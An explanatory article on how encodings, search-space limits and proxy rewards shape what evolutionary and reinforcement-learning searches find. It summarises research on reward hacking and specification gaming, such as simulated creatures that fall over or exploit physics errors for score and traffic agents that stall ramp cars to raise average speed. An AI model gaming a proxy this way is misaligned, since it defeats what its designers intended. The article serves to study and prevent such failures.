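# How encodings and limits on the search space act as unstated specifications in evolutionary and learned search

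## How can an encoding specify what counts as a solution?

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. Engineers use it to find designs for lenses, robots and computer programs that nobody has worked out by hand. The user supplies an objective, which is a score for the search to maximise (called a "fitness function" in the field). The user also supplies an encoding, which is a data format for describing candidates together with a mapping that turns each description into a finished design. A search can return only what its encoding can describe, so the choice of encoding partly determines what counts as a solution, although people who worry about a search going wrong mostly worry about the objective.

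Suppose an engineer wants a fast walking robot. The objective is the distance covered in a trial, and the encoding is a list of numbers for leg lengths and motor timings. A robot on wheels might cover more ground, but the search cannot produce one because the list has no entry for a wheel. This is true even if the engineer never thought about wheels.

### The evolutionary loop

Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a system that illustrates the steps. In 1999 and early 2000, it evolved swimming and crawling creatures in a physics simulator on ordinary desktop computers.

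A run starts with about 300 random genotypes, which are the data that the search varies. Each genotype is a graph whose nodes describe body parts and the small control networks inside them. The mapping builds a body from the graph, repeating a part wherever the graph points to it more than once. The body and its controller are the phenotype. The simulator then puts the creature in water or on land for 10 to 50 simulated seconds and computes its score, which in most runs depends on how far its centre of mass has moved.

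The program then copies the best 20% of genotypes unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly draws two creatures and usually takes the higher scorer as a parent. It produces offspring by copying a parent or combining it with a second one, and adds about two random mutations on average. A run lasts 50 to 100 generations, which took Taylor and Massey four to eight hours.

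Nothing in this loop refers to what the designer had in mind, so it can produce exploits, which are solutions that score well on the objective but are not what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers, many of them exploits. In one case, an evolved optical system met every formal requirement and beat the best previously known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The organisers picked the accounts from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection is good evidence of how exploits work but poor evidence of how common they are. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from across machine learning, including recent language models, and traces many of them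 to an underspecified reward or to a constraint that nobody had stated.

### Three effects of an encoding

An encoding influences the result of a search by determining which solutions can be expressed, how many genotypes produce each one, and which solutions are one mutation apart. In a very small system, all of this can be counted. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved programs of exactly six instructions, each drawn from 200 possible instructions, which gives 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, different programs. Every program reads three true-or-false inputs and produces one true-or-false output. Only 256 such functions exist, so the search will return one of them whatever the objective rewards. It cannot return a function of four inputs or one that remembers its previous input.

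The programs are spread very unevenly over the 256 functions. When Hu and colleagues drew a billion programs at random, almost 109 million computed the function that always returns "false", and 772 computed the function they used as their hard target. Seventeen functions did not appear at all. We can't tell from this sample whether six instructions are too few to express those seventeen or whether the programs for them are just extremely rare, but the difference would hardly matter for a search that gets no guidance from the objective. The spread is uneven because a function that needs only one working instruction leaves the other five free to be almost anything, so a huge number of programs compute it, while a function that needs four leaves only two free.

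Such imbalances can override the objective. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied this effect in models of evolving populations. Suppose few genotypes encode a good improvement on the current solution and many encode a mediocre one. Mutation is likely to produce the mediocre one first, and it can take over the population before the better one appears. According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review of this literature, frequent phenotypes appeared in these models orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found the same effect in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a short recursive procedure draws from nine integers. They enumerated all 46,118,408 genotypes within a fixed range, and in their population simulations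 common figures of moderate fitness could displace rarer and fitter ones. These are models of biological populations, and an engineer's run may use different population sizes and mutation rates, but the mechanism needs only mutation, selection and an uneven mapping.

An encoding also determines how far apart solutions are. In ordinary binary notation 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a search that flips one bit at a time needs four flips to get from 7 to 8. In Gray code, another code for the same integers, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so one flip is enough. Both codes give each integer one genotype, but they differ in locality, the degree to which small changes to the genotype make small changes to the phenotype. Rothlauf, in *Representations for Genetic and Evolutionary Algorithms*, treats locality as one of the basic properties of an encoding, along with redundancy, and Shastri and Frachtenberg (2020),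 in *Revisiting Locality in Binary-Integer Representations*, analyse it for bit-string codes of this kind. In the six-instruction programs, 73.8% of single mutations left the function unchanged. Most of the others changed it slightly, but a fair number altered four or all eight entries of its output table.

Whigham (1996), in *Search Bias, Language Bias, and Genetic Programming*, supplied the terms for sorting these effects. Language bias concerns the form of the structures a system can create at all, and search bias concerns how it creates new ones. The set of expressible solutions is thus a matter of language bias. The number of genotypes per solution and the distances between solutions belong with search bias, since they only make some expressible solutions likelier to come up than others. Whigham's doctoral thesis (1996) expresses the language bias as a grammar separate from the learning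 system. Whigham also tried a weaker arrangement in which every legal program stayed legal but the run itself made some of them more probable.

Taylor and Massey's creatures were subject to both kinds of bias. A limit on the number of body parts, generally from 4 to 10, was language bias, because with the limit at 10, an eleven-part creature could not exist. Adjustable terms that made mutation favour oscillators over other control components were search bias, because they made creatures without oscillators less likely but still possible. A longer run or a larger population can offset a search bias against an exploit, but no amount of computing will produce a solution that the encoding cannot express.

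### The creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system, later rebuilt by Taylor and Massey, that evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. The bodies were made of connected blocks, and the encoding left the number, shape and arrangement of the blocks largely open. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims at first scored land creatures by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like crawling. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid. They toppled over at the start of the trial, converting their potential energy into speed, and some somersaulted to travel further.

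A tall object that falls over really does move, so the simulation and the score were both accurate. Sims still allowed tall bodies but changed the trial so that each creature settled before its motion was measured.

### What a height cap specifies

A limit on height would have been another remedy. In an invented example, a trial lasts 10 seconds and is scored by how far the centre of mass moves along the ground. A rigid, uniform body 30 m tall has its centre of mass 15 m up, so if it pivots about its foot and falls flat, that centre ends up about 15 m to the side. Starting from a lean of one degree, the fall takes about seven and a half seconds, which is within the trial. A walker one metre tall that moves at 1 m/s covers 10 m, so the falling body wins. If the encoding can describe only bodies up to 2 m tall, the best fall yields about 1 m and the walker wins, even though the objective is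 the same.

In general, a fall scores half the body's height, and a walk scores speed multiplied by time. With these figures, the two scores are equal at a height of 20 m. A cap just below 20 m could still favor falling early in the search, because the first generation has no good walkers and a newly evolved shuffler might manage only 0.2 m/s.

| Tallest body allowed | Distance from falling | Early shuffler (0.2 m/s) | Good walker (1 m/s) |
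|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m | 2 m | 10 m |
| 19 m | 9.5 m | 2 m | 10 m |
| 2 m | 1 m | 2 m | 10 m |

With a cap of 19 m, the walker is the best solution in the search space, but the search may never reach it, because falling bodies will crowd out the shufflers from which walkers could evolve. Taylor and Massey ran into a similar problem with swimmers that gave a single push and then drifted to a halt. These beat nearly everything else in the early generations, and the population often got stuck with them. A useful cap has to make the exploit worse than the first clumsy attempts at the intended behaviour, which may require a much tighter limit than comparing finished designs would suggest.

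The 2 m height cap acts as a specification because it separates acceptable solutions from unacceptable ones. The designer asks for the member of the search space S with the highest value of the objective f, so changing S can change the answer, just as changing f can. Moving the cap into the objective, by giving every body over 2 m the worst possible score, would leave the best solution the same. The cap also rules out bodies the designer might have liked, such as a long-legged walker 3 m tall.

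Capping the height removes tall bodies from the search space, whereas a new objective only re-ranks the candidates, so tall bodies remain and may do well under the new score too. Peter Krčah found this when he bred simulated creatures to jump, a case that Lehman and colleagues also record. His first objective was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that stood still. Krčah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The search now produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better, although it had not jumped. A height cap would have reduced the scores from both exploits, though perhaps not enough. The creatures that did jump stood about 15 cm tall and rose about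 7 cm, while a 15 cm body that turns upside down might lift its foot by nearly 15 cm.

Fixing the simulator is the right repair when a score depends on false physics. Some of Sims's swimmers gained speed by twitching small body parts quickly, which made numerical errors accumulate into free energy. More accurate arithmetic removes that exploit without affecting real swimming, but better physics would not have stopped the tall creatures from falling. In practice, researchers combine remedies. Nick Cheney and colleagues found their simulated soft robots vibrating across the floor because very small bodies led the simulator to take time steps so coarse that the robots sank into the ground. The team increased the damping, corrected the time-step calculation and raised the minimum body size. The first two repairs changed the simulator, while the third changed which robots could count as solutions.

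Designers seldom write such limits down as requirements, and they often add them for some other reason, such as saving computing time. Taylor and Massey list their limit on body parts among the run settings, beside the population size, and do not say what it is meant to prevent. When a limit works, the exploit never appears, so nobody learns that the limit was preventing it.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let a learning algorithm adjust a simulated robot's leg dimensions together with its way of moving, and allowed each dimension to vary by up to 75% either way from the original. The experiments section says the range is there "to preserve the original intended structure of the design". Ha adds only in the discussion at the end that unrealistic designs may result without it. With the range in place, a four-legged robot raised its average score from 3,447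 to 5,789. Several of its leg parts finished almost at the limits, with lengths of up to 174% of the original and radii as low as 25%, so the range helped determine the robot's shape. When Ha tried a scaling with no such bound, the search produced an extremely tall two-legged walker that completed its course by falling over and landing at the exit. Anyone who reused the code and widened the range to get a better score would be changing the specification, but could not learn this from the passage that introduces the range.

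## Does restricting the candidates provably prevent exploits?

With a 2 m height cap, no body in the search space could travel further by falling than a good walker could by walking. Reinforcement learning has a theory of when a restriction like this is guaranteed to prevent exploits. A reinforcement learning agent acts step by step in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The candidates are policies, and the search space is the set of policies the agent can end up with. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked for which sets of policies a designer can maximise an imperfect reward without any risk of making the agent's behaviour worse.

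### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The theory compares two reward functions. The true reward R₁ measures what the designer wants, and the proxy R₂ is the objective that training maximises. J₁(π) and J₂(π) stand for the total that a policy π earns on average under each, with later rewards counting for less. The pair is hackable relative to a policy set Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

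J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if the set of allowed policies, Π, contains two policies π and π′ such that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If Π contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no series of improvements in the proxy can reduce the true reward. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if it is equivalent, meaning both rewards rank all the policies in Π identically, or trivial, meaning at least one of the rewards gives every policy in Π the same total.

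Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that decides whether to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It has eight possible plans, from cleaning nothing to cleaning all three rooms, and a plan's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Plans that the proxy ranks the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
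| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) above bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) above kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) |

A designer can thus safely leave at most one room out of the reward and ignore only moderate differences between rooms. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details are safe to omit, even in this tiny example. The designer has to check that the reward doesn't rank any two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

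Restricting the set of plans can make a bad proxy unhackable. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for one room at most, which leaves four plans. With the attic-only proxy from the second row, cleaning the attic scores 1 on both rewards, cleaning either of the other rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The two rewards never rank two of these plans in opposite orders, so the pair is now unhackable. But the restriction also rules out cleaning all three rooms, which was the best plan and tied for the top proxy score.

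### Why slight changes to a policy are enough

The guarantee disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy in the first row, which ignores the kitchen, was safe on the eight plans but is no longer safe. One policy always cleans just the attic and earns 1 on both rewards. Another cleans the attic and the kitchen on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth, so it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. The first policy has the higher proxy reward, although the second is much better for the owner.

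Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. On any policy set that contains an open set, two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable must be equivalent. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set, so a useful proxy is unhackable there only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

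The proof rests on a simple fact about how rewards add up. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is then

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This is linear in the visit counts F. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of visit counts, and moving a policy's counts in that direction raises its return at a constant rate.

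If two rewards are not equivalent, they increase in different directions, so some small steps raise one and lower the other. When the directions are 10 degrees apart, a step in a random direction has a 1 in 36 chance of raising the proxy and lowering the true reward. At 1 degree the chance is 1 in 360, and it reaches zero only when the directions coincide. Skalse and colleagues prove that an open set of policies allows small steps in every direction in which visit counts can change, so it must include some of these harmful steps. Because each reward's direction is the same everywhere, two rewards that agree completely in one small region also agree across the whole set.

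The theorem still applies under several restrictions that look sensible, because each leaves a set of policies that contains an open set. An engineer might consider only policies whose return is close to the best possible, only those that choose one action at least 99% of the time in each state, or only those that take a dangerous action at most 1% of the time.

Forbidding the action leaves a smaller environment with fewer actions, and the theorem applies to that environment too. The ban gives a guarantee only if the two rewards agree about everything the agent can still do, or if one of them has become trivial. A robot that cannot enter the kitchen leaves it dirty, but it meets this condition under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, because the proxy and the true reward are then identical for every policy, random or not.

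### Finite policy sets

Theorem 2 gives a more encouraging result for finite policy sets, such as all the deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state) in an environment with finitely many states and actions. For any true reward on such a set, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

To prove this, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into its negative, which would reverse every ranking. With finitely many policies there are gaps between the returns, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first tie is the proxy. For the cleaning robot, if the true reward is 1 for each room, a designer can set the proxy reward for the kitchen anywhere from 0 to 2 without putting any two of the eight plans in the wrong order. Random policies remove this freedom because their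 returns fill the gaps. Some infinite sets of policies contain no open set, such as a fixed policy together with all the mixtures of two others. Skalse and colleagues show that these sets sometimes allow such a proxy and sometimes do not.

The 2022 statement of Theorem 2 required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. If the set has only two policies and the true reward favours one of them, any non-trivial proxy either favours the same one, which makes the two rewards equivalent, or favours the other, which makes them hackable. Adding more policies on the same line does not help, because every non-trivial reward ranks them in order along the line, in one direction or the other. Three policies whose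 visit counts form a triangle are enough to restore the theorem, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the correction as minor.

Even the corrected Theorem 2 guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as the attic-only reward was on a set of just eight plans. To certify a particular proxy, the designer would have to know how the true reward ranks the policies, but designers use proxies because they cannot easily measure the true reward.

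A finite set may also be too large to check. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid with four moves per square has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies, and a language-model agent that can write its own commands has vastly more. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large task spaces with finitely many samples, because the samples miss rare, high-loss states.

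### Errors in the simulator

So far the environment has been correct and only the reward has been wrong. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers instead exploited a fault in the simulator, gaining energy from numerical errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues extend the theory to such cases. They compare two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. One describes the real environment, and the other describes a simulator or a world model (a learned simulator in which an agent can plan or train). The pair is exploitable relative to a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher return than another under the first model and a lower return under the second.

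The result matches Theorem 1 on policy sets that contain an open set, where every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable. The old proof does not carry over because changing the transition probabilities also changes the visit counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare the slopes of the two return functions as the policy's action probabilities vary.

Exploitation is possible even with only two policies. In an example from their proofs, an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it earns nothing forever. Suppose the agent must choose one of two actions and repeat it at every step. One action is safe, the other causes a fall 10% of the time, and the model swaps the two. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the safe policy is worth 10 and the risky one about 5.3, but an agent that plans with the model will choose the risky one.

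A bad reward can also rank two policies in the wrong order. But for rewards, Theorem 2 guarantees a safe but inexact alternative on nearly every finite set of policies, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that there is no such guarantee for models. Their counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no model is exploitable, but none is inexact in the way a counterpart to Theorem 2 would require. They know of no simple condition that separates safe from unsafe model errors on finite sets of policies.

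They therefore turn to a weaker requirement. Two models are ε-exploitable if one of them favours some policy over another by more than ε while the other model favours the second policy by more than ε. A designer who can live with small disagreements needs to rule out only the large ones. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, this is certain whenever the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon

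H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The model error δ is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set of next states after a single action. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so reducing the error a hundredfold extends the horizon only about ninefold. A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

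This guarantee holds on every policy set, so the designer does not have to restrict the candidates. Instead, it restricts how far ahead the agent's score looks. Someone who cares about distant consequences would have to leave part of that concern out of the objective, which creates a new proxy. The formula is also pessimistic in most cases, although the two-policy example shows that it cannot be improved in general. In two exploitable three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula could rule out only disagreements above 8.79 and 8.52.

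### How often training finds the exploit

A hackable pair has an exploit somewhere in the policy set, but training may never reach it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training does reach one in small artificial environments, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. Theorem 1 implies that nearly all of these pairs are hackable. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy became stronger. People do not write rewards at random, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk from any real proxy, but it shows that hacking was much less common than hackability in these experiments.

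Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested more realistic proxies. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: directing autonomous cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They define optimisation power as the "effective search space of policies", which depends on the size of the agent's neural network, the length of training, the available actions and the quality of the observations. Increasing it therefore resembles widening Π, although a larger network or longer training can also make policies easier to reach without adding any to Π.

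As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly as the agents' behaviour changed. In one traffic task, for example, the true reward depended on commuting time and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The true reward did not fall for the other four proxies, and in one version of Riverraid larger networks did better on both rewards.

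In one experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the action space directly while keeping the network size fixed. The traffic agent sets the acceleration of each car it controls, and they rounded its output to the nearest multiple of a step size ε (unrelated to the tolerance above). As the steps became finer, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a designer watching only the proxy would not have noticed the harm.

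The result is a trend in a single environment with networks from 2022, but it is direct evidence that a coarser action space can reduce the damage from a bad objective. The theorems do not explain this result or prove that coarse actions are safe. They do not cover continuous states, which the traffic environment has, and even in a finite version, an agent that could choose randomly among the rounded accelerations would still have an open set of policies.

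### Guarantees close to a known policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in the later paper *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement to rule out every possible reversal "clearly too restrictive" and instead judge a proxy against a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy qualifies if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

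Their main theorem covers any policy that never takes an action in a state where the base policy would never have taken it. For such policies,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy moves further away, so that χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 and an improvement is no longer certain.

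The guarantee therefore depends on restricting the candidates to states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits or takes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the definition lets the two rewards diverge without limit outside those states and actions, and that strong optimisation may well lead an agent there.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on their theorem in the traffic and insulin tasks. In the traffic task, the true reward (in thousands, where values nearer zero are better) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after unrestricted training on the proxy, −1.15 with the penalty and −0.93 after training on the true reward itself. The corresponding figures in the insulin task were −72.6, −599.0, −47.6 and −43.4. The penalty results are for the best strength they tried, and finding it required measuring the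 true reward, so a designer who has only the proxy might do less well.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition of Skalse and colleagues but applies it only to the comparison between a reference policy and the best policy under a proxy corrected by human feedback. It proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected proxy does not rank these two policies in the wrong order. This result is useful only if the reference policy is already acceptable, because the new policy may be no better.

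## What do direct and generative encodings each tend to find?

Search bias makes a search more likely to find some expressible solutions than others. Comparing direct and generative encodings makes this bias easy to see. In a direct encoding, each part of the genotype describes one part of the solution. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel picture takes 784 numbers, and a mutation to one number changes one pixel. In a generative encoding, parts of the genotype act as rules that the mapping from genotype to solution applies many times, so a single mutation can change many parts of the solution at once.

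### Growing a table from rewriting rules

An L-system is a set of rules for replacing symbols in a string. Aristid Lindenmayer devised L-systems in 1968 to model the growth of multicellular organisms. Each round replaces every symbol that has a rule at the same time, much as cells divide in parallel. Hornby and Pollack (2001), in *The Advantages of Generative Grammatical Encodings for Physical Design*, evolved L-systems that build tables. In their system, the finished string is a list of commands for a cursor, which moves through a three-dimensional grid and fills every cell it enters.

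One of their examples, which draws a tree, has two rules:

P0(n) → [ P1(1.5n) ] up forward(3) down P0(n − 1), if n > 1

P1(n) → { [ forward(n) ] left } × 4

A closing square bracket returns the cursor to where it was at the opening one. The commands `up`, `down` and `left` turn it by 90 degrees, and curly brackets repeat their contents four times. Starting from `P0(4)`, the first round gives `[ P1(6) ] up forward(3) down P0(3)`. The second round turns `P1(6)` into four branches of length 6 and starts a new tier three cells higher, with `P1(4.5)`. The process stops when n reaches 1, leaving a tree with three tiers of branches, of lengths 6, 4.5 and 3. The same two rules give five tiers when they start from `P0(6)`. A mutation that changed the number of repeats from 4 to 3 would remove a branch from every tier.

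Hornby and Pollack evolved tables, rewarding height, surface area and stability and penalising surplus material. They compared L-systems of 20 rules with a direct encoding, a plain list of up to 20,000 cursor commands, running each 100 times. The L-systems reached a significantly higher average score, and did so faster. More than half of the direct runs settled on poor structures, and none produced a complex regular one. Most L-system runs ended with good tables, and even the low-scoring tables had repeated parts.

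The direct encoding could have expressed many of the same tables as the generative encoding. One evolved L-system of 123 symbols built a table of 1,280 filled cells. A cursor can visit 1,280 connected cells in fewer than 2,560 steps, making at most one turn before each step, so a list of about 5,100 commands could have built the same table. The direct search never found anything like it because it would have had to discover each leg separately and then change all the legs in the same way at once. In Whigham's terms, this difficulty is a search bias. Both encodings shared a language bias, since a cursor that moves one cell at a time can build only a single connected object.

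### Computing each part from its position

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network of mathematical functions, such as sines and bell curves, that computes each part of a solution from that part's coordinates. To draw a picture, a program gives the CPPN each pixel's x and y coordinates, and the CPPN outputs that pixel's shade. Kenneth Stanley introduced the idea in 2007 as a simpler substitute for biological development, in which chemical gradients help determine what each cell becomes based on its position.

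Take a grid five cells wide and eight cells high, and a CPPN that adds a bell curve of x to a sine wave of y:

output = exp(−x²) + sin(πy/2).

A cell is black (■) if the output exceeds 0.5. The first four rows are:

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 ■ | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| y = 1 | 1.02 ■ | 1.37 ■ | 2.00 ■ | 1.37 ■ | 1.02 ■ |
| y = 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 ■ | 0.37 | 0.02 |
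| y = 3 | −0.98 | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.63 | −0.98 |

These rows form a cross with a gap beneath it, and the next four rows repeat them. The bell curve makes the left and right halves match because it has the same value at x and −x, and the sine wave produces the repetition. The genotype needs only two functions and four connections, even for a grid a thousand rows high. One mutation to the connection between y and the sine wave changes the spacing of all the crosses.

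A direct encoding needs 40 numbers for the same picture. If each cell is black or white at random, only about one picture in 268 million (2²⁸) has both the mirror symmetry and the four-row repeat. But a direct encoding can blacken a single corner cell by changing one number, whereas the CPPN needs extra functions that are large at that corner and close to zero everywhere else. Evolution can add those functions, so the irregular picture is still expressible but much harder to reach.

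*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional CPPN to design soft robots. Each robot was built on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid of cubes, which could each be empty, soft, stiff or one of two kinds of muscle that expanded and contracted in opposite phases. The direct encoding stored five numbers per cube, 5,000 in all. The CPPN took a cube's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned its material. Over 35 runs with each encoding, the CPPN robots travelled much further than the directly encoded ones. The CPPN robots had large patches of a single material that worked like muscles or bones, and they galloped, jumped or crawled like inchworms. The directly encoded robots looked like random mixtures of cubes that pushed against each other, and they barely improved in 1,000 generations.

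This comparison probably overstates the effect of the encoding. Cheney and colleagues evolved their CPPNs with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks, adds nodes by mutation and protects new designs from early competition. They used a standard genetic algorithm for the direct encoding, so part of the difference may come from the search algorithm. A population of 30 is also small for a genotype of 5,000 numbers.

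### HyperNEAT and irregular problems

HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to set the weights of a neural network, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The designer gives every unit a position on a grid. For each possible connection, the CPPN takes the coordinates of the two units, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and returns the weight. NEAT evolves the CPPN.

In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011), Clune, Stanley and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. Their main direct encoding used the same algorithm but evolved every weight separately. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run as far as possible in six seconds. Its controller had 800 weights, and some of the best CPPNs described them all with 9 nodes and 26 links.

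When the joints were identical, HyperNEAT clearly beat the direct encodings. All of its gaits were regular, with the legs moving together or with one leg out of step. Most directly encoded robots flailed, tripped and eventually fell. When Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit, only the HyperNEAT robots kept going for longer than six seconds on average. A robot that lurches forward and then falls can score reasonably well in a short trial, but someone who wants a running robot would not want that gait. HyperNEAT's regular encoding made such gaits less likely, even though the objective did not include lasting gaits.

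The positions of the units also influenced the gaits. Clune and colleagues tried four ways of ordering the legs on the grid, with 50 runs each. All four gaits with left-right symmetry came from orderings in which the two left legs were neighbours, and all seven with front-back symmetry came from orderings in which the two front legs were. In 23 of the 25 gaits with one leg out of step, that leg had the highest coordinate. A designer could easily choose the ordering arbitrarily, without realising that it affects how the robot runs.

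To make the task less regular, Clune and colleagues gave some of the robot's 12 joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. HyperNEAT still did better with one faulty joint, but the direct encodings did better with 8 or 12, though not all of those differences were statistically significant. In a simpler task, the search had to reproduce 81 target weights. The share of weights with the same value varied between versions, and the rest were random. When 90% were the same, HyperNEAT soon set all its weights to the common value, then spent hundreds of generations without learning to make the exceptions. After 1,000 generations, the direct encoding tied with HyperNEAT at 90%, lost at 100%, and was ahead on every less regular version.

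Irregular problems might simply be harder for any method, so Clune and colleagues tested a hybrid called HybrID. It runs HyperNEAT first, then copies the resulting weights into a direct genotype and lets evolution adjust them one at a time. On the robot task it improved on HyperNEAT by these amounts:

| Faulty joints | Improvement over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 64% |
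| 12 | 44% |

The gains were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints, and the hybrid also beat both direct encodings at every level. So the better solutions existed within the same 800 weights, but HyperNEAT had not found them. In some runs, the second phase visibly changed only a few connections and left the overall pattern intact.

These results support a fairly limited claim, that regularity helps when the problem itself repeats, as with four similar legs, and the encoding easily produces the repeated pattern. Van den Berg and Whiteson's *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT* found that several benchmark tasks on which HyperNEAT had done well needed only trivial patterns, which a CPPN with at most one hidden node could generate. HyperNEAT's performance fell quickly when the tasks were made harder. Helms and Clune's *Improving HybrID* describes most real-world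 problems as mostly regular with some irregularities, and purely generative encodings have trouble with the irregularities.

Recognising handwritten digits seems to be such a problem. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (Verbancsics and Harguess, 2013) tested HyperNEAT on MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images. HyperNEAT alone classified 23.9% of the test images correctly with an ordinary network and 27.7% with a convolutional one, which applies the same local filters across the whole image. When HyperNEAT set only the earlier layers and backpropagation (the usual way of adjusting weights to reduce error) trained the rest, the figures rose to 58.4% and 92.1%. The encoding isn't the only cause of the difference, because backpropagation used all 60,000 training images in the final training, whereas HyperNEAT alone had evolved on 300 per run. Still, Verbancsics and Harguess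 give the same explanation as Clune and colleagues, that a change to the CPPN alters the whole pattern of weights when the task may need a change to just one weight.

Generative encodings can do better than direct ones on larger problems. Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017), in *HyperENTM*, evolved networks that had to store a sequence of bit vectors in an external memory and repeat it. The direct encoding did best on small vectors. With nine-bit vectors, only HyperNEAT found any solutions, and only when the researchers started it with a CPPN that favoured connections between nearby units. Some of these networks could then copy vectors of 1,000 bits without further training. Regularity was very useful here, but part of it came from the starting CPPN that the researchers had designed.

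### What a mutation does to a walking robot

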